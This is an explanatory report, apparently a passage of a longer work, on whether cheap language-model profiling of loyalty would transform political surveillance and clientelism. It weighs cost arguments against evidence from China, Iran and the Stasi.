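# How Cheap AI Profiling Could Change Political Surveillance and Clientelism

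## What loyalty profiling is and how rulers and parties use it

Loyalty profiling means recording and judging whether a named person supports, tolerates or opposes those in power. Security services and political parties both do it, and they usually produce a dossier, a file that combines scattered facts about one person with a judgment of their loyalty. It may be a folder, a database entry or a village organiser's page of notes. This work took a great deal of labour when people had to do all the reading. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that reading, which raises the question of how much easier they make political control.

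In *Political Control*, Hassan, Mattingly and Nugent (2022) use the term for the tactics leaders adopt to secure compliance and limit resistance. They deliberately group punishment with reward, because beating a protester, arresting a dissident's brother and giving out welfare with conditions attached all serve those aims. They write about the state, but parties use similar means to win and hold support. This report therefore uses "political control" to mean getting people to comply with or support a ruler or party by threat, punishment or reward.

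A government can put a whole district under curfew or raise everybody's pension without knowing what any one resident thinks, but it needs profiling to punish or favour individuals according to their politics. Individuals have good reason to hide their politics. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, which means expressing safe views and concealing real ones. In the theory of dictatorship set out in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020), a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from everyone else relies on benefits that go to supporters and opponents alike. Being able to identify those opponents lets the ruler punish the few and spend less on the many.

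### Political surveillance and clientelism

Political surveillance means gathering information about people's political views, contacts and activities on behalf of those in power. The information comes from documents, devices and informants, who secretly report on others to a security service. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who spies on the person reports what was said in their conversations. Loyalty profiling uses both kinds of information, though conversations usually reveal more about loyalty than purchases do.

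Clientelism means giving people benefits on condition that they support a party or politician. In an ordinary spending programme, eligibility depends on things like being a farmer, being poor or living in the right district, rather than on whether you voted for the politician (Hicken 2011, *Clientelism*). Patronage is the form of clientelism in which the benefit is a public job or contract. Scholars do not use the two words consistently. Trantidis (2025), in *Clientelism*, treats them as interchangeable, while some of the writers Hicken surveys reserve patronage for public jobs alone.

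Golden (2023), in *Accidental Cumulation in Studies of Clientelism, Vote Buying, and Governance*, notes that recent research mostly applies the word "clientelism" to handouts just before an election, whereas earlier scholars used it for a lasting relationship of favours and loyalty. The older sense fits profiling better, because there is little point in keeping a file on someone you will deal with only once.

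A party that trades benefits for support has to check that clients give that support. The secret ballot hides their votes, so the party watches what they do in public. Hicken mentions whether a client attends rallies, whether she turns up at the polls and which sticker she puts in her window. Trantidis points out that many clients owe more than a vote. They join the party, endorse a candidate or give money, and much of that happens in public. Brokers do much of the monitoring. They are local go-betweens who know voters, hand out benefits and deliver votes for a party. A broker is typically someone who already has local standing, such as a landowner, a minor official or a respected shopkeeper.

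### Five steps from information to consequence

Profiling and the punishment or reward that follows it involve five steps. It is useful to consider them separately because a machine may do one step at almost no cost but be no help with the next.

1. Collecting: getting hold of posts, messages, phone records, membership lists and gossip.
2. Tying: attaching the information to a named person. This is trivial for a signed petition and can be hard for an anonymous account. Working out which real person stands behind such an account goes by the name of deanonymisation.
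3. Judging: reading the material and forming a view of the person's loyalty.
4. Deciding: choosing a punishment, a reward or nothing.
5. Carrying out: making the arrest, blocking the promotion, delivering the bag of rice.

An informant mostly collects information, while a broker may do nearly all the work of collecting, judging, deciding and carrying out. Brokers often do this without writing anything down, which makes them much harder to replace than filing clerks. Judging someone's loyalty is separate from deciding what to do about it. An officer may feel sure that someone is hostile and still leave them alone because they are popular or because an arrest would expose the informant. Carrying out a decision then requires people who obey. Lian (2026) writes in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that "seeing is not enforcing", since a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey.

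### One file, two readers

A hypothetical teacher in a provincial town applies to become deputy head of her school. Her file holds four facts. She once organised a petition about the broken heating and collected two hundred signatures. Her brother-in-law belongs to an opposition party. Online, she writes mainly about hiking and occasionally complains about power cuts. Two years ago she went to a governing-party rally on a bus the school had arranged.

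A police officer reads this and wonders whether the woman could cause trouble. The petition shows that she can organise people, and her brother-in-law connects her to others who might want to cause trouble. The rally counts for little, given the bus. The officer recommends against promoting her, perhaps with a note to look again in six months.

The local party boss reads the same file before a spring election. The boss values the petition most, because two hundred people were willing to sign something for her. The brother-in-law is awkward, but he also gives her a reason to want protection. The promotion would cost the party nothing, since the state pays the salary, and she would owe somebody a favor for it. The boss recommends her for the job, on the understanding that she will bring colleagues to the next rally.

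The officer and the boss did the same work to collect and tie the facts, and most of the same work to read them, but they use the facts for different purposes. Anything that makes the file cheaper to compile therefore makes it cheaper for both. The example also shows why "loyalty" is an awkward word for what they are judging, since the petition counts against her in one office and in her favour in the other, and neither reader has found out what she thinks of the government.

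### Three uses that need different information

A security service hunting for a few dangerous opponents needs detailed information about them, including their private messages, contacts, plans and sources of money. Many of these people take care to leave little behind, and the service may have to look through a great many harmless people to find them. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) distinguish confirming the identity of a suspect the state already has on file from picking out "risky" individuals among millions whom nobody yet suspects. They consider the second a different kind of problem, at which AI is far less reliable.

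To sort a whole population into supporters and others, a party or ministry needs a little information about everyone, such as party membership, turnout, attendance at rallies and public posts. A wrong guess about one household may hardly matter if the aim is to decide which streets to canvass or which villages get a new road first. It matters much more if the guess determines whether that household gets a food parcel. The main difficulty is people who say nothing about politics where anyone can record it, and in many places that could be most people.

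Vetting people for jobs is easier in some respects. Applicants come forward under their own names, with documents and referees, so the work of tying records to the right person is nearly done from the start. The list is short and the official has time. But applicants know that someone will look, so they delete posts, join the party and get photographed at the right event. The official is also less interested in what applicants are like now than in whether they will follow instructions in three years' time, when it is inconvenient. The standard of proof can be very low, because turning down an applicant needs no trial and often no explanation.

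All of these can apply to the same person. The teacher is due to be vetted, the officer half suspects she is an opponent, and the boss has already marked her street as doubtful.

### What a language model does with text about a person

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a large language model as an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. The user gives the model text and an instruction in ordinary language. The model writes its answer one small piece at a time, each a plausible continuation of everything before it.

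A model can do the judging step, or at least produce a first draft of it. Given several years of the teacher's posts, it can write a paragraph about her political views, or fill in a form with her location, social group, apparent leaning and a confidence score. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who obtained such records from batches of social media posts.

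The model judges text and has no access to the teacher's private opinions. It cannot tell from the posts alone whether she wrote them sincerely, under pressure, or at all. It may well supply a political leaning when asked for one, even if the posts are nearly all about hiking. Bengio and colleagues use the term "hallucination" for inaccurate information that a model presents as fact. The confidence score is often just more text from the model, which nobody has checked against how frequently such answers are right.

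Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about three-quarters of an English word per token, so a 30,000-word file comes to roughly 40,000 tokens and a 300-word summary to about 400. Prices can differ for input and output. Some models also generate intermediate reasoning that the user never sees, and OpenAI bills that as output, so a short verdict can cost more than its length suggests.

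The rule of thumb applies to English. *LLM literacy series*, a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, runs a sentence about buying a train ticket through several models' tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. The English version takes 13 tokens, and the counts for other languages vary considerably with how much of each language was in the training data. The same dossier can therefore cost more to process in one country than in another.

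Older tools left more of the reading to people. A keyword search finds only posts that contain chosen words. If the teacher writes "another romantic evening by candlelight, thank you, minister", a search for "corrupt" or "resign" misses it, while a language model has a fair chance of recognising it as a complaint about power cuts. The search also wrongly flags her lesson notes on the revolutions of 1848. Schneier calls censorship by keyword "coarse and easy to bypass", and profiling by keyword has the same weakness.

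Face recognition, which spread through police forces in the 2010s, is mainly a tool for the tying step because it matches a face in a crowd to a name in a database. The match doesn't show whether that person came to protest, to watch or to catch a bus.

The scoring systems of the same decade did judge people, but mostly from information already sorted into categories, such as fines, debts, purchases and journeys. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) gives the example of China's Social Credit System, which it describes as aggregating and classifying large amounts of data to score behaviour. China's pandemic health codes, which Anastasopoulos and Lian discuss, reduced each person to green, yellow or red, and the colour could decide whether someone was allowed to travel. A system like that cannot use a long, rambling letter to the editor, but a language model can combine the letter with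 a fine and an informant's report and produce a written judgement, with reasons that an official can read. Those reasons may be wrong, and fluent prose makes errors harder to notice.

### What counts as cost

Cost here covers money, staff, time and political risk. Money pays for data, computers and tokens. Staff are the officers, informants, clerks and brokers, who need wages, training and supervision. Time matters because a file that arrives after a teacher has been appointed is of little use for blocking the appointment.

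Political risk is the least obvious of these and the hardest to quantify. Hassan and colleagues stress that people resist control, whether it comes through violence or conditional benefits. Mistakes add to the danger. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that false positives, people the system wrongly flags, build up grievances and teach everyone else that obedience does not guarantee safety. A ruler can reduce that risk by having an official check every flag before anyone acts on it, but this creates a backlog and uses up some of the staff and time that the machine saved.

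## The view that the cost of labour was the main protection

One answer to how much AI changes political control is that it changes a great deal, because the cost of labour was the main thing holding control back. On this view, officers' time was too scarce to spend on people who didn't seem to matter. Language models make reading cheap, so people who were once too unimportant to bother with lose their protection. The argument runs roughly as follows:

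1. Records of what many people do and say already exist, and governments can get them.
2. What governments lacked was enough people to read those records.
3. Language models can read them for far less than people cost.
4. Rulers and parties use what is cheap.
5. They will therefore profile many more people, and control them more closely.

This view combines arguments from judges, lawyers, technologists, political scientists, journalists and the head of an AI company, though no single writer sets it out quite like this. Many of them are writing about the United States, and they write much more about police and spies than about party machines.

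### Following one car for four weeks

The argument from cost is older than language models. American police fixed a GPS tracker to a Jeep driven by Antoine Jones, whom they suspected of leading a cocaine conspiracy, and tracked it for 28 days without a valid warrant. In *US v. Jones* (2012), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the constitution, which restricts searches, but disagreed about why.

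Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, objected to the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have taken a large team of agents, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, which only an unusually important case could have justified. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that limited resources and community hostility ordinarily restrain the police, but that cheap, secret tracking escapes both checks. She also asked whether people expect the government to work out their political beliefs from their movements "more or less at will".

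Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour and assumed that following someone covertly takes five agents, because a lone agent is easy to spot and easy to lose.

| Way of following a person | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covertly | $275.00 | $184,800 |
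| One car with a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $33,600 |
| GPS device on the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

The five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device. Almost all of the difference is wages. With a beeper, an older device that sends out a radio signal, two agents still have to follow the target by car day and night. With GPS, two agents spend an hour fitting the device and an hour removing it.

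The legal scholar Harry Surden argues that high costs can work like an unwritten right, because they stop officials from doing things that no law forbids. Bankston and Soltani draw on his argument and propose that a new technique should count as violating a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, though they admit the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary.

Their figures leave out the cost of reviewing the records. That omission may not matter much for one suspect in a drugs case, but for a whole town, review could be most of the total cost. GPS made it very cheap to collect location data, but someone still had to work out what the data meant.

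### Collected but unread

In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Bruce Schneier argues that phones, bank cards and apps made surveillance cheap, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to listen.

Suppose the teacher's town has 10,000 adults, and each spends half an hour a day on the phone to people elsewhere. Listening to all their calls would take about 1.8 million hours a year, which is full-time work for around 700 agents. At the wage Bankston and Soltani use, that would cost about $90 million. A poorer country would pay lower wages but need just as many hours.

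In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, Ball (2026) finds the same shortage in practice. Ball worked on the *Guardian*'s reporting of Edward Snowden's leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications. The agency wanted to "collect it all" but could not analyse that much data in real time. When Congress asked for results from a programme that had cost billions of dollars, the agency could show only that it had helped catch one $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball adds that London has cameras everywhere but nobody watching what they record.

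The al-Shabab case is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. The NSA may have had too few analysts, or its records may have contained so few terrorists that more analysts would have found little more. A scarcity of targets is less of a problem when profiling a whole population for loyalty, since everyone has some attitude to the government and every file could yield something. One way to test whether labour was the limit is to look at a security service that gained more readers. If it then opened files on many more people, a shortage of labour had been holding it back.

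The claim that the data already exist is well supported for the United States. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) points out that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the point while refusing to let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance. He worries that AI can assemble these records, which may be harmless individually, into a comprehensive picture of any person's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

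In Ball's example, someone who once linked a TikTok account to a shop to get a discount may have tied an anonymous account to their real name and perhaps their home address. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *The age of spying*, adds that the government does not need to collect anything new, because AI makes the surveillance system built after the attacks of 11 September 2001 more useful.

Stored data also let officials search a person's past, so, as Schneier notes, they no longer have to decide in advance whom to watch. Three years ago, when the teacher was of no interest to anyone, nobody would have paid an agent to read her posts. If the posts still exist on the day she applies for promotion, a model can read them all that afternoon.

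Cheaper analysis could also give governments a reason to record more conversations. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines a government recording every conversation in public places, which would probably not violate the US constitution. In the past, nobody could have sorted through that many recordings. AI could transcribe and interpret them to create "a picture of the attitude and loyalties of many or most citizens".

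This argument fits a country where nearly everyone carries a smartphone and companies sell the data, though much of that data covers locations and purchases rather than conversations. Its premise depends on how many people have said or written something political in a record that officials can get and trace to them. That number could differ greatly between a capital city and a farming district where people talk politics only at home.

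### From cheap reading to control

Language models summarise well. Schneier gives the example of reducing an hour-long meeting to a page, and the same tools can sort millions of conversations by topic. An official could then ask who has discussed a planned protest, or look for a person who gives similar instructions to a group, which may reveal an organisation. Schneier concedes that models miss important things and get others wrong, but says that humans do too and that a human analyst, unlike a model, can't be copied a million times.

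Schneier wrote in 2023, mostly about the future. Ball wrote in August 2026 that existing models are more than capable of the job, and that whether we get all-pervasive surveillance is now "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone".

Amodei goes further and finds it plausible that a sufficiently powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never shown it in anything they say or do. This prediction about future systems is hard to test, because a ruler with such a list would have little to check it against. The argument from labour costs doesn't depend on it, because even a model that could only find people who have complained in writing would find far more of them than any police force has had time to find by reading.

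An earlier version of the argument made a stronger claim about cost. *1984 finally has arrived* quotes the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who wrote that "no one has to pay a software program to monitor people's text messages". But computers, data and checking still cost money, so the full cost of a profile good enough to act on should be compared with what a human reader would charge for an equally good one.

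Schneier treats it as obvious that rulers will use whatever is cheap. He argues that governments already practise mass surveillance, so they will practise mass spying as well. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse suggests that some have begun. Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of more than seventy American law enforcement agencies, 83% of which were using GPS to track suspects. The survey shows that a cheap tool spread fast, but the police may have tracked the same sort of suspects as before while spending less on overtime.

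A ruler could do the same with language models. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, describes the current Chinese system as corrupt, costly and labour-intensive, and says the Communist Party wants one that needs few people to run. A party with that aim might cut staff, watch more people or do some of both. You could tell which by counting the people an agency watches before and after it adopts the new tools.

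The argument's last step, from profiling to control, relies a good deal on fear. Schneier expects people who know they are constantly watched to conform and censor themselves. Kendall-Taylor and her colleagues largely agree, and add that the regime then needs less physical repression. They may well be right, but the fear comes from people's belief that they are being watched, so a convincing rumour of surveillance might have much of the same effect without any AI profiling.

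Rewards are different, because a ruler who wants to give benefits only to supporters has to know who they are. Schneier and Sanders (2025) come closest to discussing this in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, a response to reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting group in the Trump administration, wanted to replace federal staff with AI. They warn that if AI ran welfare programmes, a leader could change a single instruction to favour one group and disadvantage another. They do not say how the system would identify each group's members, but it could use loyalty profiles.

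Whether the authorities use profiling to punish or to reward, researchers can test its effect by comparing people the authorities profile closely with similar people they leave alone. If the profiled group protests less, or votes more often for the ruling party, the profiling is probably affecting their behaviour.

### Fewer people who might refuse

Labour is a political risk to a ruler as well as an expense, because anyone employed to watch other people might refuse. Any of the 700 agents listening to the teacher's town could lose a recording, warn a friend or go to a newspaper. Replacing them with software saves their wages and leaves only a few technicians who might refuse.

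In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that autocracies are limited by their need for humans to carry out orders, because most humans will only go so far. Democracies have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, but he fears that a government could use AI tools to get round them, because so few people are needed to operate the tools. Schneier and Sanders say something similar about civil servants, whose numbers and long careers act as "ballast" against sudden change. Swapping one AI system for another would be much simpler than replacing tens of thousands of civil servants.

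Rulers can also keep their officials and use AI to watch them more closely. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think or do. AI is making officials easier to observe, since it can merge and analyse records about them that were once kept in separate systems. Leaders can then identify and punish, on a large scale, those they consider disloyal.

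The argument may be strongest for the state's own officials. The state already knows their names and holds their personnel files, work emails and records of which documents they opened, so it doesn't have to buy data or identify anonymous people.

*Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) presents monitoring subordinates and replacing them as two ways to address an old problem. Dictators cannot trust the people who work for them, and the most capable are the most dangerous, so dictators tend to hire for loyalty and end up with a badly run state. AI could flag a change in a local official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. As the title suggests, Gunitsky is not convinced that this will work as dictators hope.

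Reading files and making arrests are usually separate jobs, and language models could mainly replace people in the first. Weber expects robots to start arresting dissidents in China, but for now arrests require police officers. How much a ruler gains from needing fewer watchers depends on who has refused orders in the past. If it was mostly clerks and analysts, software removes a real obstacle. If it was mostly police, soldiers and local officials, the ruler will still need them, and the gain depends on whether closer monitoring frightens them into obeying.

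## The view that organisation, honest information and force are the real limits

The opposing view is that rulers will still depend on other people. The slow, dull work of reading files, it holds, was never what held rulers back. They could manage with poor files if they had an organisation that reached into workplaces and apartment blocks, reports that frightened or ambitious people had not distorted, and enough people willing to use force if everything else failed. Without these, even good files would help them little.

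Much of the evidence comes from China, which is a hard test for this view. China has spent heavily on surveillance technology, so if machines could replace the rest of the apparatus anywhere, they should be able to do so there.

### The calibration dilemma

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian focus on errors rather than labour. Any system that estimates how risky people are needs a threshold, a score above which the authorities treat someone as a threat. Suppose a system rates every adult in the teacher's town from 0 to 100 and gives her 62, mostly because of the petition. If the threshold is 60, she is a suspect. If it is 70, she is not, and she becomes the new deputy head. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but punishes more innocent people, and raising it does the reverse. Officials can choose which mistake they would rather make, but they will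 make some of both. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma".

They don't expect better AI to remove it. Active dissidents are so rare that even a very accurate system would flag mostly harmless people. Citizens also learn which words, routes and contacts attract attention and avoid them, so a model trained on last year's behaviour goes out of date. Local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want stability and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance, and the companies selling the software overstate its reliability.

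The dilemma is real, but it predates AI. Secret police who kept card indexes also had to decide how suspicious someone had to be to count as a threat. If a language model wrongly flags fewer people and misses fewer threats than they did, the ruler still faces a trade-off between the two errors, but a less severe one.

The consequences of a mistake also vary a lot. Jailing a popular shopkeeper by mistake might start a riot, whereas wrongly passing over the teacher disappoints one person. Anastasopoulos and Lian mostly have the first kind of mistake in mind. They accept that AI is useful for recognising people already on file, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human officers. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin, who had been demonstrating alone.

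### Health codes, Henan and Iran

Governments may also keep changing which mistake they would rather make. Anastasopoulos and Lian call the result "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control at a sensitive moment, then, when people get angry, abruptly loosen it and use propaganda to repair the damage.

Their main example is China's pandemic health codes. The system wrongly gave some people a red code, which sent them into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In October 2022, banners on Beijing's Sitong Bridge attacked the surveillance state and the "dictator". The next month, protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, so there were no words for censors to ban. On 7 December, the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. Official messages switched from declaring a "people's war" on the virus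 to promoting self-care, while the authorities detained or pressured some protesters.

Thresholds explain only part of this. The codes were supposed to measure the risk of infection, and people were angry about lockdowns that would have been miserable even if every code had been correct. The economy was also under strain.

A case in Henan province is closer to political profiling. After a corruption scandal at rural banks there in 2022, depositors tried to withdraw their money, and local officials reportedly turned their health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian say this exposed the "panopticon bluff", a term they base on Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is watching. People may stop obeying a supposedly all-seeing system once they see that a local official can manipulate it.

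But officials knew whom they wanted to stop, and no algorithm misjudged the depositors. The episode shows how easily officials could confine people once they had a list of names and a way to act on it. Confining the depositors didn't settle the dispute, and in July a protest over the frozen accounts ended in violence.

After the 2022 protests, the Iranian authorities installed AI-driven street cameras to detect women who broke the compulsory dress code, but many women kept defying it. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that millions of people in all 31 provinces joined an uprising in January 2026, the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

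This is good evidence that cameras could not replace gunmen. It is weaker evidence about loyalty profiling, because cameras set up to detect uncovered hair don't identify organisers. Nobody knows how many people would have protested without the cameras, either. Iran does support Lian's point that surveillance is not enforcement, since a government that can name every one of millions of protesters still needs people willing to shoot them.

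### The party behind the cameras

In *The Sentinel State* (2023), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that Chinese surveillance is above all labour-intensive. He pieced together how the system works from the yearbooks and gazetteers that local governments publish, which sometimes include sensitive information.

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei calls labour and organisation the backbone of China's surveillance system. Communist Party committees at every level oversee domestic security and divide the work among security agencies, universities, neighbourhood committees and state-owned companies. The party controls so many jobs and opportunities that it can recruit millions of informants, most of them unpaid. Local officials and informants do most of the checking on the whereabouts of "Key Individuals", who include people who repeatedly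 petition the government. Around sensitive dates, such as the annual National People's Congress session, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target.

In *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei says that technology makes the Chinese system much more powerful than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. But he points out that a mask can defeat a camera, while people can't tell which of their colleagues is an informant. He also doesn't think that equipment saves money. Cameras need constant cleaning in a dusty country, and the local governments that pay about 85% of the domestic security budget are short of cash.

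Even the health codes relied on this organisation. Pei told the China Media Project that phone tracking was crucial during the pandemic, but so was "grid management", which divides communities into units of about 300 families and assigns someone to watch each one. Pei doubts that the Chinese system can be exported whole, because a foreign government that buys the cameras can't buy the Chinese Communist Party's organisation along with them.

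Pei estimates that two mass surveillance programmes cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population, and thinks that adding another 1% could overwhelm the system. Of his findings, this is the hardest to reconcile with the view that cheap AI profiling changes everything. If watching one person at a sensitive time takes five people, a model that finds twice as many suspects may create more work than it saves.

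The reply is that most of the weaknesses Pei describes are weaknesses of cameras and phones. He says that grid management struggles to combine its attendants' reports, but language models are good at that kind of work. He also says the system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. That is partly because there are too few people to read what future organisers have written, if they have written anything down. Pei also admits that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, because the details are secret.

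Pei thinks the protests of November 2022 surprised Beijing partly because they happened on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty. Officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from the capital, where the Politburo was not meeting. An instant summary of people's posts would have been of limited use to officials who had no authority to act on it.

Officials may also resist a system that works. Gunitsky describes Zero Trust, a Chinese system that compared records in more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* is right that AI makes disloyal officials easier to find, but someone powerful has to want to find them, and a leader who punished all 8,700 would have to replace them.

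### What rulers don't hear

In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) question the common assumption that AI favours autocracies because they can use it without oversight or public accountability. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, treat the lack of oversight as a weakness, arguing that AI can feed a dictator's own distortions back to him.

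Suppose a district chief who wants a promotion reports that everyone in the district is content. A model trained on such reports predicts that the district will be quiet, so the government sends the police elsewhere. The few officers left record fewer incidents, and the next version of the model makes the same prediction with more confidence. In a democracy, a journalist, a court or an opposition politician might point out the mistake, but few people can safely do so in a dictatorship, and the leader may believe the figures.

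The essay partly answered the historian Yuval Harari, who had suggested that AI could turn the concentration of information from a dictatorship's main handicap into its main advantage. Farrell, who co-wrote the essay, concedes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023) that it offered "plausibility claims", and turns to a doctoral student, Eddie Yang, for evidence.

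Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI was less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression, because fear had kept people's real opinions out of the data. The drop in accuracy was larger in a crisis, when people said what they really thought. Adding more censored data barely helped, but Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

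The Twitter result weakens the argument as applied to today's models. Developers train language models on text from many countries, so the models may already have learned from some of the uncensored material that Yang had to add.

How much self-censorship matters depends on what the ruler wants to know. A government trying to foresee a revolt needs to find out what people hide, but a party boss who rewards people for coming to rallies needs only an accurate list of who came, whether or not their support is sincere.

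If AI makes repression easier, it might even lead rulers to make worse decisions. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises the stakes of losing power. The dictator then cares more about loyalty than competence when choosing subordinates, and so makes more bad decisions.

Gunitsky adds that engineers have to maintain the machines. A ruler usually can't judge their work, and they could delay an alert or change what the system flags unnoticed. Software may reduce the number of people a ruler has to trust, but those who remain are much harder to check.

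### Parties that don't check

A similar argument applies to clientelism. Cheap monitoring is very valuable if parties have to check on voters, but some political scientists now call that assumption misleading. They point out that recent studies have found remarkably little monitoring of individual voters, and that politicians hand out benefits even where they know people can accept them and vote for someone else.

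Golden reviews several reasons handouts might still be worthwhile. A party may be paying its own supporters to turn out, which anyone at the polling station can see. Voters may feel obliged to return a favour, or the handout may work as a signal rather than a purchase. Parties sometimes get round the secret ballot by, for instance, asking voters to photograph their ballot papers, but Golden doubts that they can do this widely or for many elections in a row, and a language model can't observe how people vote in secret.

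Cheaper checking will change little if parties never needed to check on voters, but the evidence describes what parties did when checking was expensive, and some parties may have given it up for that reason. Profiling could also help a party choose whom to target by suggesting who is likely to respond to a handout, even if nobody checks on them afterwards. The critique also mainly concerns votes, whereas a party can spend years watching someone it has put in a public job.

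### Where the two views part

The two views lead to different expectations on five questions.

1. How much of the old cost was reading and judging? If most of the money and staff went on reading, language models remove a large expense. If they went on recruiting informants, following people and making arrests, most of the bill remains.
2. Are machine judgements accurate enough for each use? The answer may be yes for canvassing and no for arrests.
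3. Does a list change behaviour without more enforcers? It might if people are afraid of being on it, or if the punishment is as cheap as a refused promotion. It does less if every name needs a team of five.
4. Do parties need brokers for more than information? A party that uses them only to find out who its supporters are could replace them with software. One that relies on their standing, favours and friendships could not.
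5. Can law and company rules restore the cost? Courts could limit what governments collect, and AI companies could refuse to do the reading. Neither will help much if officials ignore the courts or can run a good enough model on their own computers.

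## What it cost secret police to keep files on loyalty

How much language models change political surveillance depends partly on what work the people who kept the files did. Some secret police lost their archives when their governments fell, and historians have used the records to count staff, informants and cases. The best evidence comes from East Germany and Soviet Lithuania. Researchers also have the records of Saddam Hussein's party in Iraq. China's government still controls its archive, so the Chinese figures are outsiders' estimates.

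### Who worked for the Stasi

*Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, by the historian Jens Gieseke, puts the Stasi's full-time staff at about 91,000 shortly before the agency's end, in a country of 16 million people. The number of informants is less certain. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reports that in 2008 the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs raised the estimate for 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000. Staff and informants together made up about 17 in every thousand East Germans.

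The Stasi's growth helps test whether a labour shortage had held it back. Its staff rose from 12,000 in 1954 to 52,000 in 1973 and 85,000 in 1989, according to the German periodical Zwie-Gespräch (1994). The last figure is slightly lower than Gieseke's. Zwie-Gespräch attributes the growth to added tasks, including vetting people for sensitive jobs, curbing applications to emigrate, gauging the public mood and assessing individuals' political views.

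The Stasi used extra staff to investigate more people, which fits the view that a shortage of labour had limited how many it could investigate. But the leadership seems to have wanted more investigations first and then hired people to carry them out. A government that wanted files badly enough could pay for them, even if its secret police were as inefficient as East Germany's.

Most of the 91,000 Stasi staff had jobs other than judging people's loyalty. The handbook that includes Gieseke's volume has separate parts on the departments that checked passports at the border, intercepted radio signals, followed and arrested people, ran prisons, opened post and tapped telephones. The Stasi also had a guard regiment, and Zwie-Gespräch reports 3,772 staff who protected East German leaders and their foreign guests.

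The officers who ran informants were the closest to the work of profiling. Stasi-Mediathek, an online selection of Stasi documents with commentary, estimates that the Stasi had 12,000 to 13,000 of these officers at the end of its existence, about one in seven of its staff. Each was responsible for a region, an institution, a group of people or a particular subject. They recruited and met informants, investigated suspects and vetted people with special powers. On average, there were about 15 informants and 1,300 residents per officer.

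Even with 189,000 informants, the Stasi wanted more help collecting information. It also had 33,000 "social collaborators for security", helpers with looser ties to it who, according to Stasi-Mediathek, were supposed to reduce the workload of officers and informants. The Stasi didn't normally use them directly against suspects.

In the introduction to *Aktenlage*, a volume on the value of the Stasi's files as evidence, Henke and Engelmann (1995) point out that informants were often hardest to recruit where the Stasi needed them most. The leadership complained for decades that too many informants were party members, that officers recruited them without a clear purpose and that they supplied poor information. AI would have read the poor reports faster, but it would not have found an informant inside a suspicious circle of friends.

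### From a tip to a full file

The Stasi called its effort to sort the population by loyalty "Who is who?" In a speech to his officers, the minister for state security, Erich Mielke (1971), described it as a large number of separate processes that should help to establish people's inner attitude to socialism.

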